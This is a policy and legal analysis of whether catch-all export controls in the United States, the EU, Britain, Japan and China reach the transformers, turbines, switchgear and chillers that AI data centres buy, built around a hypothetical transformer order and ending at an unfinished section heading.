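# Catch-all end-use export controls on power and cooling equipment for AI facilities

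## Catch-all controls and the equipment an AI facility buys

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods may leave a country. Most apply to a list of goods defined by their technical properties, and anyone who wants to ship a listed good to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. A catch-all control depends on a good's purpose or user. It requires a licence for any good, listed or not, once the seller knows that the good will serve a restricted purpose or the government tells the seller that it will. Governments designed these controls to keep ordinary industrial goods out of nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and the United States has since extended the method to advanced computing. A large cluster of AI chips also needs transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers, but no published rule appears to name such equipment on the ground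 that it serves AI. The open questions are whether existing catch-all controls cover that equipment anyway, and what a new one would have to contain.

### A transformer order

Suppose an engineering contractor in Malaysia orders two large transformers from a factory in Ohio. Each is rated at 120 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the unit of transformer capacity, close to a megawatt for most loads) and steps a 132-kilovolt grid connection down to 33 kilovolts. Because the transformers are in the United States, they fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exports of civil goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military applications. The exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. Its entries describe goods by type and often by a performance threshold, and none describes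 an ordinary power transformer. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulation, an item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99. Most EAR99 goods can go to most destinations without a licence.

Transformers are not on the control list because an entry could not single out AI facilities. An entry for every unit above 100 MVA would be easy to add, but it would cover every aluminium smelter and city substation that uses a unit of that size, as well as an AI site in Malaysia, because they all use the same machine. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech he gave as a senior export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, Nilsson (2000) put the unlisted share of American exports at over 95 per cent. He described the principle of catch-all controls as regulating the end use or the end user rather than the equipment's capabilities.

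End-use controls depend on what a good is for, while end-user controls depend on who receives it. If the Malaysian contractor were on BIS's Entity List, a public list of foreign parties, that listing alone would trigger the licence requirement. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats that prohibition, like the control list, as strict liability, meaning that sellers are liable even if they didn't know they were violating it. Many end-use controls apply only if the seller knows about the end use or has been officially notified of it, which makes them less of a burden on honest sellers but harder to enforce.

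### Iraq and the origin of the method

The United States had applied a catch-all to nuclear purposes since the early 1980s, by Nilsson's account, but the general version arose from two conflicting developments. As the Cold War ended, Western governments shortened their control lists, and the number of American export licences fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. Over the same period, Iraq was buying low-level dual-use goods for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. During the 1980s, American officials granted 771 dual-use licences for Iraq and withheld approval from 362, many times the usual rate of refusal, but they could refuse only exports that required a licence.

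On 1 July 1990 CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their export controls, dropped thirty categories of equipment from its list, including the skull furnaces that Iraq had on order. According to *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony from the Wisconsin Project, which argues for stricter controls, the White House stopped the furnaces only after the manufacturer had crated them for shipment. BIS records that President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, the formal name of the American catch-all, on 13 December 1990.

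The furnaces are an imperfect guide to transformers. Few civilian businesses need to melt the metals that a skull furnace melts, so there were few innocent reasons to buy one. Transformers have so many civilian uses that a catch-all control on them has to depend almost entirely on what the seller knows about the end use.

### What the seller knows and what the government tells it

BIS defines knowledge in the EAR to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The definition dates from 1996, but it had little effect in borderline cases until 28 July 2025, when the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts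 to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that the BIS settlement was based on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, as well as on what it actually knew. Morgan Lewis calls the penalty the first of its kind. It is a weaker warning to a transformer maker than its size suggests, because chip-design software has a much narrower range of buyers.

In practice, the standard requires a seller to inquire before shipping if an order raises a red flag. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller who sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. A seller who does see one must ask about the end use, end user and destination, and weigh the answers. If doubts remain, the seller either drops the deal or submits the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. Telling sales staff not to ask does not protect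 the company. The guidance calls this self-blinding and warns that BIS would usually count it against the company in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also be attributed to the firm.

Some of the classic warning signs in this guidance apply well to the Ohio factory's sales. A buyer might decline installation and testing that the factory normally provides, give a freight forwarder as the final destination, or order a transformer whose voltage or frequency does not suit the local grid. But a real data-centre developer would do none of these things, because it has an obvious use for the equipment, wants the manufacturer's engineers on site and probably pays on ordinary terms. None of the 29 red flags that BIS had published by late 2025 names power or cooling equipment, though many concern chip factories and supercomputers. BIS did tell sellers of AI chips, in May 2025 guidance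 summarised by Morgan Lewis, to be wary of a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, but it has not told transformer sellers to ask about chips.

The factory's engineers need the load, the redundancy plan and often the site layout to design the units, and those details may well show that the customer is building data halls. They are much less likely to show which chips will go inside, whether the chips have a licence, or who will rent them.

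Official notice spares the seller that guesswork. Nilsson recalled that exporters had complained in the early years that they could not tell which buyers worried the government, so officials created a process for informing them, either by letter or through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Once informed, an exporter needs a licence for the transactions described, even if they look harmless. In the United States the private notice is called an "is informed" letter, and BIS has used such letters for goods as ordinary as ethane. The method suits equipment that doesn't reveal its end use, provided that the government knows where the equipment is going.

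### From the grid connection to the chiller

A 100-megawatt site draws about as much power as 80,000 American homes do on average. The electricity comes from the grid at high voltage, or from gas turbines that the owner installs when a grid connection would be too small or take too long. Wove's *Ansaldo AE94.3A Gas Turbine*, a page on a tariff look-up site, lists the GE LM6000, a turbine derived from aircraft engines, at over 40 megawatts. Three would power the site, and a fourth would cover repairs. Utilities and refineries can use the same turbine, but a hospital would need a much smaller one.

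The main transformers lower the voltage for distribution around the site, and dozens of smaller ones lower it again beside the data halls. Switchgear, made up of cabinets of circuit breakers and switches, connects the circuits and disconnects a faulty one before it damages the rest. At 33 kilovolts the whole site draws about 1,800 amperes, an ordinary current for industrial switchgear. If the supply fails, batteries power the computers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Hospitals buy the same kind of generator for backup power.

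Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, a coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a separate water loop. Chillers then cool that water by refrigeration, although a site in a cool climate, or one whose chips tolerate warm water, can release much of the heat through outdoor coolers and buy fewer chillers. If 80 of the 100 megawatts reach the computers, the plant must remove about 80 megawatts of heat, or 22,700 refrigeration tons. Many buyers outside the AI industry also use chillers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1999), in a tariff ruling on a gas-fired Carrier chiller, described the unit's purpose as heating and cooling commercial buildings.

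The coolant distribution unit is the only item from which an exporter can infer much about the buyer. A hospital ward or a bottling plant has no use for one, but a weather service or a university with a supercomputer does, so the unit is evidence of dense computing rather than of AI.

The quantities below are rough engineering estimates, calculated by dividing the load by common unit sizes and allowing for few spares. The last two columns give the usual classification, but a particular model can be classified differently.

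| Equipment | Quantity for 100 MW | Equally useful elsewhere? | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 3–4 of 40 MW | Factory or refinery; too large for most hospitals | EAR99 or a residual turbine entry | Unlisted |
| Main transformer | 2 of 120 MVA | Heavy industry, city substation | EAR99 | Unlisted |
| Local transformer | About 40 of 2.5 MVA | Hospital or factory | EAR99 | Unlisted |
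| Switchgear | Dozens of panels | Hospital or factory | EAR99; some control systems listed | Unlisted |
| Diesel generator | 34–40 of 2.5–3 MW | Hospital or factory | EAR99; portable sets listed | Unlisted |
| Coolant distribution unit | 30–65 of 1–2 MW | Other dense data centres | Usually EAR99 | Unlisted |
| Chiller | About 16 of 5 MW | Hospital or factory | Listed, few destinations | Unlisted |

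A Department of Energy guide to identifying controlled goods places chilled-water systems with a continuous capacity of 29.3 kilowatts or more under entry 1B999 of the American list. That threshold is enough to cool a restaurant, and a five-megawatt chiller has about 170 times the capacity. According to the guide, the licence requirement applies to North Korea and Iraq, so the entry would not stop a sale to Malaysia or China. Another Department of Energy document reproduces the entry with wording that includes process-control systems designed for the power industry, which could cover some of the controls sold with turbines and substations. An exporter would need to check both documents against the list in force on the day of shipment. The European list, Annex I to the EU Dual-Use Regulation, follows what the international control regimes have agreed and has no equivalent of these low-level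 American entries.

Gas turbines need more care because governments closely control some of them. The strict entries cover aircraft engines that incorporate certain advanced technologies, and marine engines, including industrial models adapted for ships. A turbine that generates electricity on land normally falls outside both. However, BIS's *CCL Index* also has an entry for gas turbine engines outside the controlled aircraft and missile classes, so a seller should not assume that a machine built around an aircraft engine is EAR99. Both the American and European lists also cover technology for making advanced turbine blades, such as those cast from single-crystal alloys, whether or not the blades are for aircraft. A manufacturer might therefore need a licence to email the production method for a turbine's blades even if it can ship the whole turbine without one.

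Nuclear power equipment is a further exception, because the American list covers generators, turbine sets and heat exchangers specially designed, prepared or intended for use with nuclear plants. The word "intended" adds a test of purpose to the list itself, and equipment an AI developer bought for its own reactor would meet that test. The European list mainly covers the reactor and components made specially for it. Cooling heat exchangers made of titanium or certain nickel alloys can fall under entries on both lists aimed at chemical weapons, although the stainless steel ones common in data centres ordinarily do not.

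### What makes a cluster unauthorized

A seller's knowledge of a buyer's purpose has legal effect only if a rule restricts that purpose. Running an AI data centre is lawful in most places, so a control on power equipment would need a narrower target, such as unauthorized clusters. An unauthorized cluster is a large group of AI chips assembled or used without a licence or permission that the applicable law or agreement requires. Which clusters are unauthorized therefore depends on the law or agreement in force at the time.

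One meaning of "unauthorized" comes from American controls on chip exports. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country needs licensed chips even if it operates elsewhere. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement dates from November 2023. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that runs on unlicensed chips is unauthorized in this sense.

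Until recently, BIS treated renting differently, advising that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies from those same places access to a significant volume of computing power. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 across the facility, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power.

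That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With their servers and cooling, 750 such chips draw roughly one megawatt, so a tenant using 1% of a 100-megawatt site could bring the operator under the rule. BIS exempted the recommender systems of online retailers and social media companies. Operators that already served tenants covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable, so it may remain unclear for some time whether a cluster that was renting out chips in October 2026 was authorized.

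The rule covers chips, servers and related software and technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can also impose the requirement by informing a party that specified items pose an unacceptable risk, but this power is part of a control on computing items and does not appear to extend to transformers. An international agreement that capped the size of clusters would use a different test, perhaps computing power alone, regardless of who owned or rented the chips. The factory in Ohio can read the size of the load from its own drawings, which would be useful under a cap on size. Under the American rule it would also have to find out who the tenants are, and it may well deliver the transformer before there are any.

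## The European Union's Article 4 and its counterparts in Japan, Britain and China

The transformer factory's export manager would have a much shorter rule to read if the factory were in Germany instead of Ohio. The European Union's main catch-all control is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. It applies directly in all 27 member states, but each state's licensing authority sends notices to exporters and decides licence applications.

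Article 4 covers dual-use items that are not listed in Annex I, the EU's control list. A transformer counts as dual-use because it can power both military and civilian sites.

### The purposes in Article 4

The broadest purpose concerns weapons of mass destruction. Article 4 applies to goods for use "in connection with" chemical, biological or nuclear weapons at any stage from development to storage, or with their detection or spread. It also covers the development, production, maintenance or storage of missiles that can deliver them. These controls apply to every destination. The phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to cover equipment only indirectly related to the weapon, such as the power supply of the plant that makes it.

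Article 4 also covers military end use, but only if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo. Military end use has an exact definition with three alternatives:

- incorporation into items on a member state's military list;
- use of production, test or analytical equipment, and components for it, to develop, produce or maintain such items;
- use of unfinished products in a plant that produces such items.

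The list does not include use by an army. An army in an embargoed country could buy a transformer for its headquarters without falling under any of the listed uses, because the transformer would not go into a weapon or a weapons factory.

The remaining purpose covers parts for military goods that were exported illegally from a member state. If a company shipped a military radar from Italy without a licence, the Italian authority could require a licence for unlisted spare parts that would keep the radar running. This is the closest Article 4 comes to a control on unauthorized clusters, because it lets a government block support for illegally exported equipment. But it applies only to parts of military items exported from a member state. A transformer is not a part of an AI chip, commercial AI chips are not military items, and a chip smuggled from Malaysia into China may never have been in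 Europe.

### From official notice to suspicion

If the German authority learns that a transformer order may be for a weapons plant, it informs the factory, which then needs a licence to export the goods. Article 4 applies if the goods "are or may be intended" for a weapons programme, even in part, so the authority does not have to show that they will serve one. The factory's application gives details of the end user, the country and the end use, and normally includes an end-use statement. The authority assesses it against the risk of diversion, foreign and security policy and international commitments. An individual licence normally lasts up to two years, but the regulation also provides for large-project licences of up to four, which would suit a site that takes deliveries over several years.

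If the factory becomes aware before the authority does that its transformers are intended for one of the three purposes, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This is milder than the American rule, under which the seller's knowledge alone creates the licence requirement. It may also apply to fewer sellers, because the regulation does not define awareness and so has no equivalent of the American "high probability" standard. Article 4 sets no deadline for the authority's answer.

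An exporter's grounds for suspicion trigger a licence requirement only where a member state has chosen to impose one. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), sixteen states have done so, though Belgium's measure covers only Flanders and Wallonia. Eleven have not, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. An Italian or Swedish transformer maker with grounds to suspect a weapons use must obtain a licence, while a German competitor with the same grounds has no such duty under Article 4.

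Oddly, the national measures in most of the sixteen states require a licence as soon as an exporter has suspicions, whereas the EU rule requires an exporter who is fully aware only to notify the authority. The difference probably has a historical explanation, and an authority that received such a notification would presumably impose the licence requirement anyway.

### A commercial cluster and a military laboratory

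A Chinese internet company might order two 120 MVA transformers from the German factory for a 100-megawatt cluster, where it would train and sell commercial AI models. China makes most of its own transformers, so the example illustrates the law more than likely trade. The factory would know that the site is an AI data centre, but none of the three purposes would apply. They would not apply even if the factory knew that the buyer had smuggled every chip in the building out of the United States, because breaking American export law is not one of them.

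The German authority could still inform the factory, but only if it had evidence that the cluster might serve a prohibited purpose, for instance because the company rented computing power to a nuclear weapons institute. Concern that China's AI industry is growing too fast, or that a commercial model might one day help the army, is too remote to satisfy the wording.

If the transformers were going to a Chinese military laboratory whose cluster will design torpedoes, the first problem would be the requirement for an arms embargo. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 recognises an arms embargo only if it comes from a decision or common position of the Council of the European Union, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding United Nations Security Council resolution. The European embargo on China rests on a declaration that heads of government made at the European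 Council in Madrid in June 1989, before the EU had its present foreign-policy instruments. The European Council is a different body from the Council, so on a literal reading the requirement is not met. An authority could argue that the declaration has the same effect as a formal embargo, but it would be putting the rule's political purpose ahead of its definition.

The order probably doesn't meet the test for military end use either. The transformer won't be built into a military item, and it arrives as a finished product. The best argument for control is that the cluster is analytical equipment for developing military items and the transformer is a component of it. That argument is weak because the transformer stands outside the building and would work equally well for a factory. It is stronger for a coolant distribution unit, whose pipes run to plates fixed on the chips. The same difficulty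 would arise in Russia, where the embargo is beyond dispute, but EU sanctions there restrict industrial goods directly, so a seller doesn't need to rely on this definition.

The answer changes if the laboratory designs nuclear warheads, because the weapons purpose applies without an embargo and is not limited to listed uses. A cluster that simulates warheads serves their development, and on an ordinary reading the transformer that powers it is for use in connection with that development. The legal conditions are met, provided that somebody discovers what the cluster is for, but a weapons laboratory could conceal this by ordering through a construction company whose drawings showed only another data centre.

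### When the buyer goes to another member state

If Germany refuses the licence for the warhead laboratory, its authority must notify the other member states and the Commission. It should also have told them when it first imposed the licence requirement, unless the transaction or the information was too sensitive to share. That exception could matter a good deal here, because evidence about a secret laboratory is likely to come from intelligence services.

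The buyer then approaches a factory in Poland. If the Polish authority has to decide on a licence, it must first check for valid refusals of an "essentially identical transaction", meaning goods with essentially identical technical characteristics and the same end user or consignee. If it finds Germany's refusal, it consults the German authority, which has 10 working days to say whether the transactions match. If the German authority doesn't reply in time, the transactions are treated as not matching. The two authorities can agree to extend the period by up to 30 working days to obtain more information. After the consultation, Poland may still grant the licence, as long as it explains the decision to the other states.

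This procedure works best for listed goods, because every exporter of listed goods has to apply for a licence. The Polish factory needs a licence for an unlisted transformer only if its own authority decides to require one. Poland must give "due consideration" to Germany's information, but it has no duty to send the factory a notice. If Poland sends no notice and the factory is unaware of the end use, the factory does not apply, so no formal consultation takes place. A buyer could also order transformers of a different rating through a new contractor and argue that the transaction was no longer identical.

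Germany has more power over the goods already in its own factory. Article 11 lets a member state require a licence for a transfer to another member state if the operator or the authority knows that the goods will then leave the EU, without being processed on the way, for a destination to which a direct export would need a licence. If the seller were a Polish company with its transformers in a German warehouse, Article 14 would require Poland to consult Germany, and a German objection within the time limit would be binding. Neither provision stops a Polish company from building a new pair of transformers in Poland.

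A European company can also arrange a sale from a factory in India, so that nothing is exported from the EU. The EU rule on such brokering covers only listed items, but fifteen states have extended it to unlisted ones, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Only seven have used the corresponding option to control technical assistance for unlisted items, and one of those, Belgium, has done so only in part. This option matters for gas turbines, which need the manufacturer's specialists for years after delivery. Controlling that servicing might eventually shut down a turbine already on site, which a control on the original sale could not do.

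### What a member state could add

Article 5 is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items linked to internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, so a transformer would fall outside it even if it powered a cluster that police used to track dissidents. Article 5 does have a useful procedure that Article 4 lacks. If all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations, so that all exporters get the same warning.

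Article 9 gives member states more freedom. A state may prohibit exports of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights considerations. It must give the Commission and the other member states its precise reasons. The article does not limit these measures to advanced technology or to items agreed in the international control regimes.

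Nineteen states have notified measures under it. Spain's national list includes ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser ingredient, while Finland's covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, according to Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. Germany's list covers systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. It also covers quantum computers, many of which need temperatures that low.

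The cryogenic entry works because few other buyers need equipment that cold. No temperature or capacity threshold would distinguish an AI facility's chiller from a hospital's. But several other German entries apply only to named destinations. Fermenters of 10 litres or more, for example, need a licence if the buyer or destination is Iran or North Korea. Germany could add a similar entry for transformers above 100 MVA going to China, though it would also cover transformers for steelworks and city grids.

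A member state could therefore list power equipment. It could probably also adopt a narrower measure, because Article 9 mentions national lists as one kind of measure, which implies that others are possible. For example, it might require a licence only after its authority had informed the exporter that the equipment could serve an unauthorized cluster. The legal risk is that the government would have to show why a data centre abroad threatened public security, which would be easier for a military cluster than for one used for online shopping.

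In *Werner* (1995), a German company had failed to get a licence to export a vacuum induction furnace to Libya. The European Court of Justice gave governments considerable room to control such exports, accepting that public security includes a state's external security and can justify national licensing of dual-use goods. The case concerned an earlier regulation, but Article 4 expressly preserves member states' right to act under the successor to the provision at issue. An industrial furnace is a reasonable comparison for a transformer, though it has fewer civilian buyers.

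A measure under Article 9 covers exports from the state that adopts it. Article 10 allows other member states to control the same item if it is on a national list that the Commission has published and the exporter's own authority has informed the exporter that the item may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* describes this process, in which the authority tells the exporter to apply for authorisation. If Germany listed large transformers, the French authority could stop a French sale without a list of its own, but it would have to know about the order. A purely end-use measure in Germany would not allow this, because Article 10 refers to items on a national list.

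### Figures and recent changes

Member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and reported 487 refusals, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They issued 18,549 individual licences, or about 38 for every refusal. "Other/non-listed items" accounted for €3.2 billion of individual licences, 9% of their value, so authorities regularly license unlisted goods. But this figure is a poor measure of Article 4 because the reporting definitions reproduced by Respectus' *EU*, an online compliance reference, group Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 together as catch-all controls, and the category's name suggests that it also contains other items.

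Reported infringements of export controls rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. These totals do not show whether any government punished an exporter for failing to report an unlisted good, or how many orders companies dropped after a call from the authority. Dropped orders may be the more common effect of a catch-all control.

The Commission can amend the lists of goods and destinations by itself, but it cannot amend Article 4. A second *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (July 2026) covers its use of that power and records seven amendments up to December 2025. Six changed the list of goods, and one removed Russia as a destination for the EU's general export licences. *Check your material master*, a page by the customs software company AEB, reports a further update to the goods list on 19 November 2026. The goods list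 follows international commitments, so the Commission could not add transformers merely because it considered AI clusters dangerous. Parliament and the Council would have to approve any new purpose in Article 4.

In *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), the European Commission announced an evaluation of the whole Dual-Use Regulation, including its shortcomings. The public consultation was due to close on 15 October 2026, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). One aim, according to the Finnish foreign ministry's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, is to examine whether the rules have kept unnecessary burdens on legitimate trade to a minimum. A proposal to require export licences for common electrical equipment would have to address that concern.

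In July 2025, the EU allowed national authorities to require a licence for certain sanctioned goods bound for any third country, once they had informed the exporter that there was sufficient reason to suspect the goods would end up in Russia or with Russian entities (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The recital describes the power as a way to investigate circumvention without a new blanket restriction. The power still applies only to listed goods, but it shows that the EU can use official notices to exporters for a purpose unrelated to the three in Article 4.

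### Britain, Japan and China

The other three governments also combine official notice with what the exporter knows, but their purposes differ.

| Law | Purposes | What triggers control |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction; narrowly defined military end use under an embargo; parts for illegally exported military goods | Official notice; awareness, which the exporter must report; suspicion in 16 states |
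| Britain | Weapons of mass destruction; military end use in embargoed countries and China; parts for illegally exported military goods | Official notice; awareness, which the exporter must report; suspicion for weapons of mass destruction |
| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | Official notice; for some goods and destinations, what the exporter learns about the use or user |
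| China | Weapons of mass destruction; terrorism; danger to national security and interests | Official notice; what the exporter knows or should know |

Britain kept the EU's older regulation when it left. Under *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), as retained in British law, the Secretary of State informs the exporter that an unlisted item may be for a weapons programme. HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* notes that the current EU regulation applies to exports from Northern Ireland, so a transformer factory in Belfast has to follow that regulation, while one in Stafford follows the British version of the 2009 regulation.

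In May 2022 Britain extended its military control to goods for use by the armed, police or security forces of the countries covered, and added China to those countries. The extension applies only when the government notifies the exporter, so exporters don't have to judge every customer's military connections. These changes removed both obstacles that the torpedo laboratory presented under Article 4. Ministers could stop a transformer for that laboratory by telling the manufacturer that it needed a licence, but the control would give them no basis to stop one for a purely commercial cluster.

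Japan's catch-all control, under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, covers most industrial goods, including those in the customs chapters for turbines, chillers and transformers, but excludes goods such as food and timber. Exporters must apply for a licence if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry notifies them that goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction, or if they learn from contracts or similar sources that the goods will be used for them. They may also have to apply if the buyer is or has been involved in such weapons work, and the ministry publishes a list of foreign users to help them check. Exports to a group of trusted countries, including the United States and much of Europe, are largely exempt.

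For conventional weapons, Japan long relied on official notices to exporters for most destinations, including China. Since 9 October 2025, exporters must also check the use and user when they sell certain goods that the ministry considers particularly useful for weapons. The same reform allowed the ministry to send notices about exports to the trusted countries, to stop diversion through them. The Japanese test applies to the development, manufacture or use of weapons. A transformer for a weapons laboratory's cluster therefore meets it more easily than it meets the EU's definition, while a transformer for a chatbot company does not meet it.

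China's catch-all is the broadest. Article 12 of the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knows or should know, or has been told by the authorities, that they may endanger national security and interests. The article also covers weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, but the "national security and interests" test can be met without a weapon, embargo or military buyer. Beijing could therefore require a licence without changing the law, by telling a Chinese transformer maker that a commercial AI cluster in Texas or Malaysia endangered China's interests.

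China also controls exports by end user. On 24 July 2026, one day after the EU adopted new sanctions on Russia, China's commerce ministry put 14 entities from eight EU member states on its export control list. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *The EU's 21st Russia Sanctions Package and China's Announcement the Next Day* that the announcement did not mention the sanctions and gave national security as its only reason. A foreign data-centre developer that depended on Chinese transformers could hardly predict such a decision from the text of the law.

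## American weapons and military controls, and the 2025 guidance on AI training

American law divides the purposes in Article 4 among several sections of part 744 of the EAR. This matters to the Ohio factory because the sections cover different goods. The sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons apply to any item subject to the EAR, including a transformer that is not on the control list. The section on military end use applies to any item for a Russian weapons factory, but only to a short list of items for a Chinese one.

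Under every section, a licence requirement arises either from the seller's knowledge or from a notice from BIS. If the notice comes after the goods have left, BIS requires the exporter to stop the shipment and obtain a licence before continuing. A transformer might then wait in a foreign port while officials consider the application.

| Section | Purpose or user | Countries | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
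| § 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear sites outside international inspection, parts of the fuel cycle | All except 22 allies | Any item subject to the EAR |
| § 744.3 | Rockets and drones | Countries of missile concern, including China, for a range of 300 km or more; nearly all countries if the rocket or drone is to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Any item subject to the EAR |
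| § 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | All | Any item subject to the EAR |
| § 744.21 | Military end use or end user | Russia, Belarus | Any item subject to the EAR |
| § 744.21 | Military end use or end user | China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Items in supplement no. 2; any item after a BIS notice |
| § 744.22 | Military-intelligence end use or end user | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea | Any item subject to the EAR |

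A supplement to BIS's *Part 744* lists 22 countries to which the nuclear section does not apply, including Britain and France. An American transformer could therefore go to a French warhead laboratory without a licence under that section. South Korea and Poland are not on the list, which BIS last amended in 2001.

BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended the missile, chemical and biological sections to more activities. It also clarified that Americans may need a licence for certain work supporting weapons programmes even if the goods involved are outside the EAR. An American engineer who puts a Korean transformer into service at a missile factory might need a licence for the work, even though the transformer's maker would not need one for the sale.

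### A military laboratory in China

Article 4 would probably miss the torpedo laboratory, but the American definitions fit it much better. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* names China directly, so its application doesn't depend on whether a 1989 declaration counts as an embargo. Military end use includes any item that "supports or contributes to" the development or production of military goods. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use. A transformer that powers the laboratory's design cluster arguably contributes to developing torpedoes, and the laboratory is a military end user in any case.

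For China, the seller's knowledge creates a licence requirement only for items listed in supplement no. 2 to part 744. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation checked to 26 August 2026, contains no transformers, switchgear or chillers. So the Ohio factory could know exactly what the laboratory does and still ship the transformers without a licence under this section. If the laboratory were in Russia, the factory would need a licence, and BIS would refuse it as a matter of policy.

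The supplement does include some plumbing under entry 2B999, which covers stainless steel piping and pumps "designed for industrial service" with a motor of at least five horsepower (3.7 kilowatts), according to FIU's *List of ECCNs Subject to Part 744 Regulations*, a university reference document. So the laboratory's chilled-water pumps may well need a licence, but the chillers they serve and the transformers that power both do not.

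A gas turbine built for a power station seems to fall outside the supplement. The supplement refers to "gas turbine engines" under entry 9A991, but the entry itself, as *Classification Details* reproduces it, covers "aero" gas turbine engines. A BIS advisory opinion also classifies engines under that entry by the aircraft that use them. The seller of a turbine derived from an aircraft engine would still be wise to ask BIS for a classification.

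BIS could close the gap for one buyer by sending the factory an "is informed" letter, because it can give notice under § 744.21 for any item. It could also add items to the supplement. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added 17 entries at once, including the one for pumps. An August 2026 amendment appears to have added certain drones and related software, which are in CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement but not in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* of December 2024.

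BIS could add chillers to the supplement in one line by citing their existing entry on the control list, 1B999. Transformers have no entry, so BIS would have to write a description. The description could be broad without much harm to ordinary trade, because the supplement applies only to military uses and users in five countries. A Chinese hospital or steelworks could still buy transformers freely unless it was itself a military end user. The supplement is therefore a better place for transformers than the main control list, at least for a government worried about military clusters, but listing them there would not restrict commercial clusters.

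BIS has proposed a broader change. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* would revise the agency's controls on military and military-intelligence users and add a category of "military-support end users". But BIS's summary of part 744, in a copy from June 2026, still limits the military section, for China, to items listed in a supplement.

### Two kinds of intelligence service

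The control on military intelligence also covers items outside the supplement. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence for any item that the seller knows is intended, even in part, for a military-intelligence end user. The section names one such body in China, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. If the Ohio factory knows that its transformers are for the bureau's data centre, it must apply for a licence, whether or not the bureau trains AI models there. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

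Section 744.22 is the clearest way in which the older controls cover power equipment for a Chinese data centre, but its coverage depends on which intelligence agency the equipment is for. China's civilian intelligence ministry is a government intelligence organisation under § 744.21, so the supplement applies and a transformer for its data centre needs no licence without a notice. Coverage under § 744.22 also depends on location. Within China, the named bureau is only an example, and other armed forces intelligence units count as well. Outside the countries to which § 744.22 applies, it covers only the bodies it names. A unit that the section does not name could therefore take delivery in Malaysia without triggering it.

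### What BIS announced in May 2025

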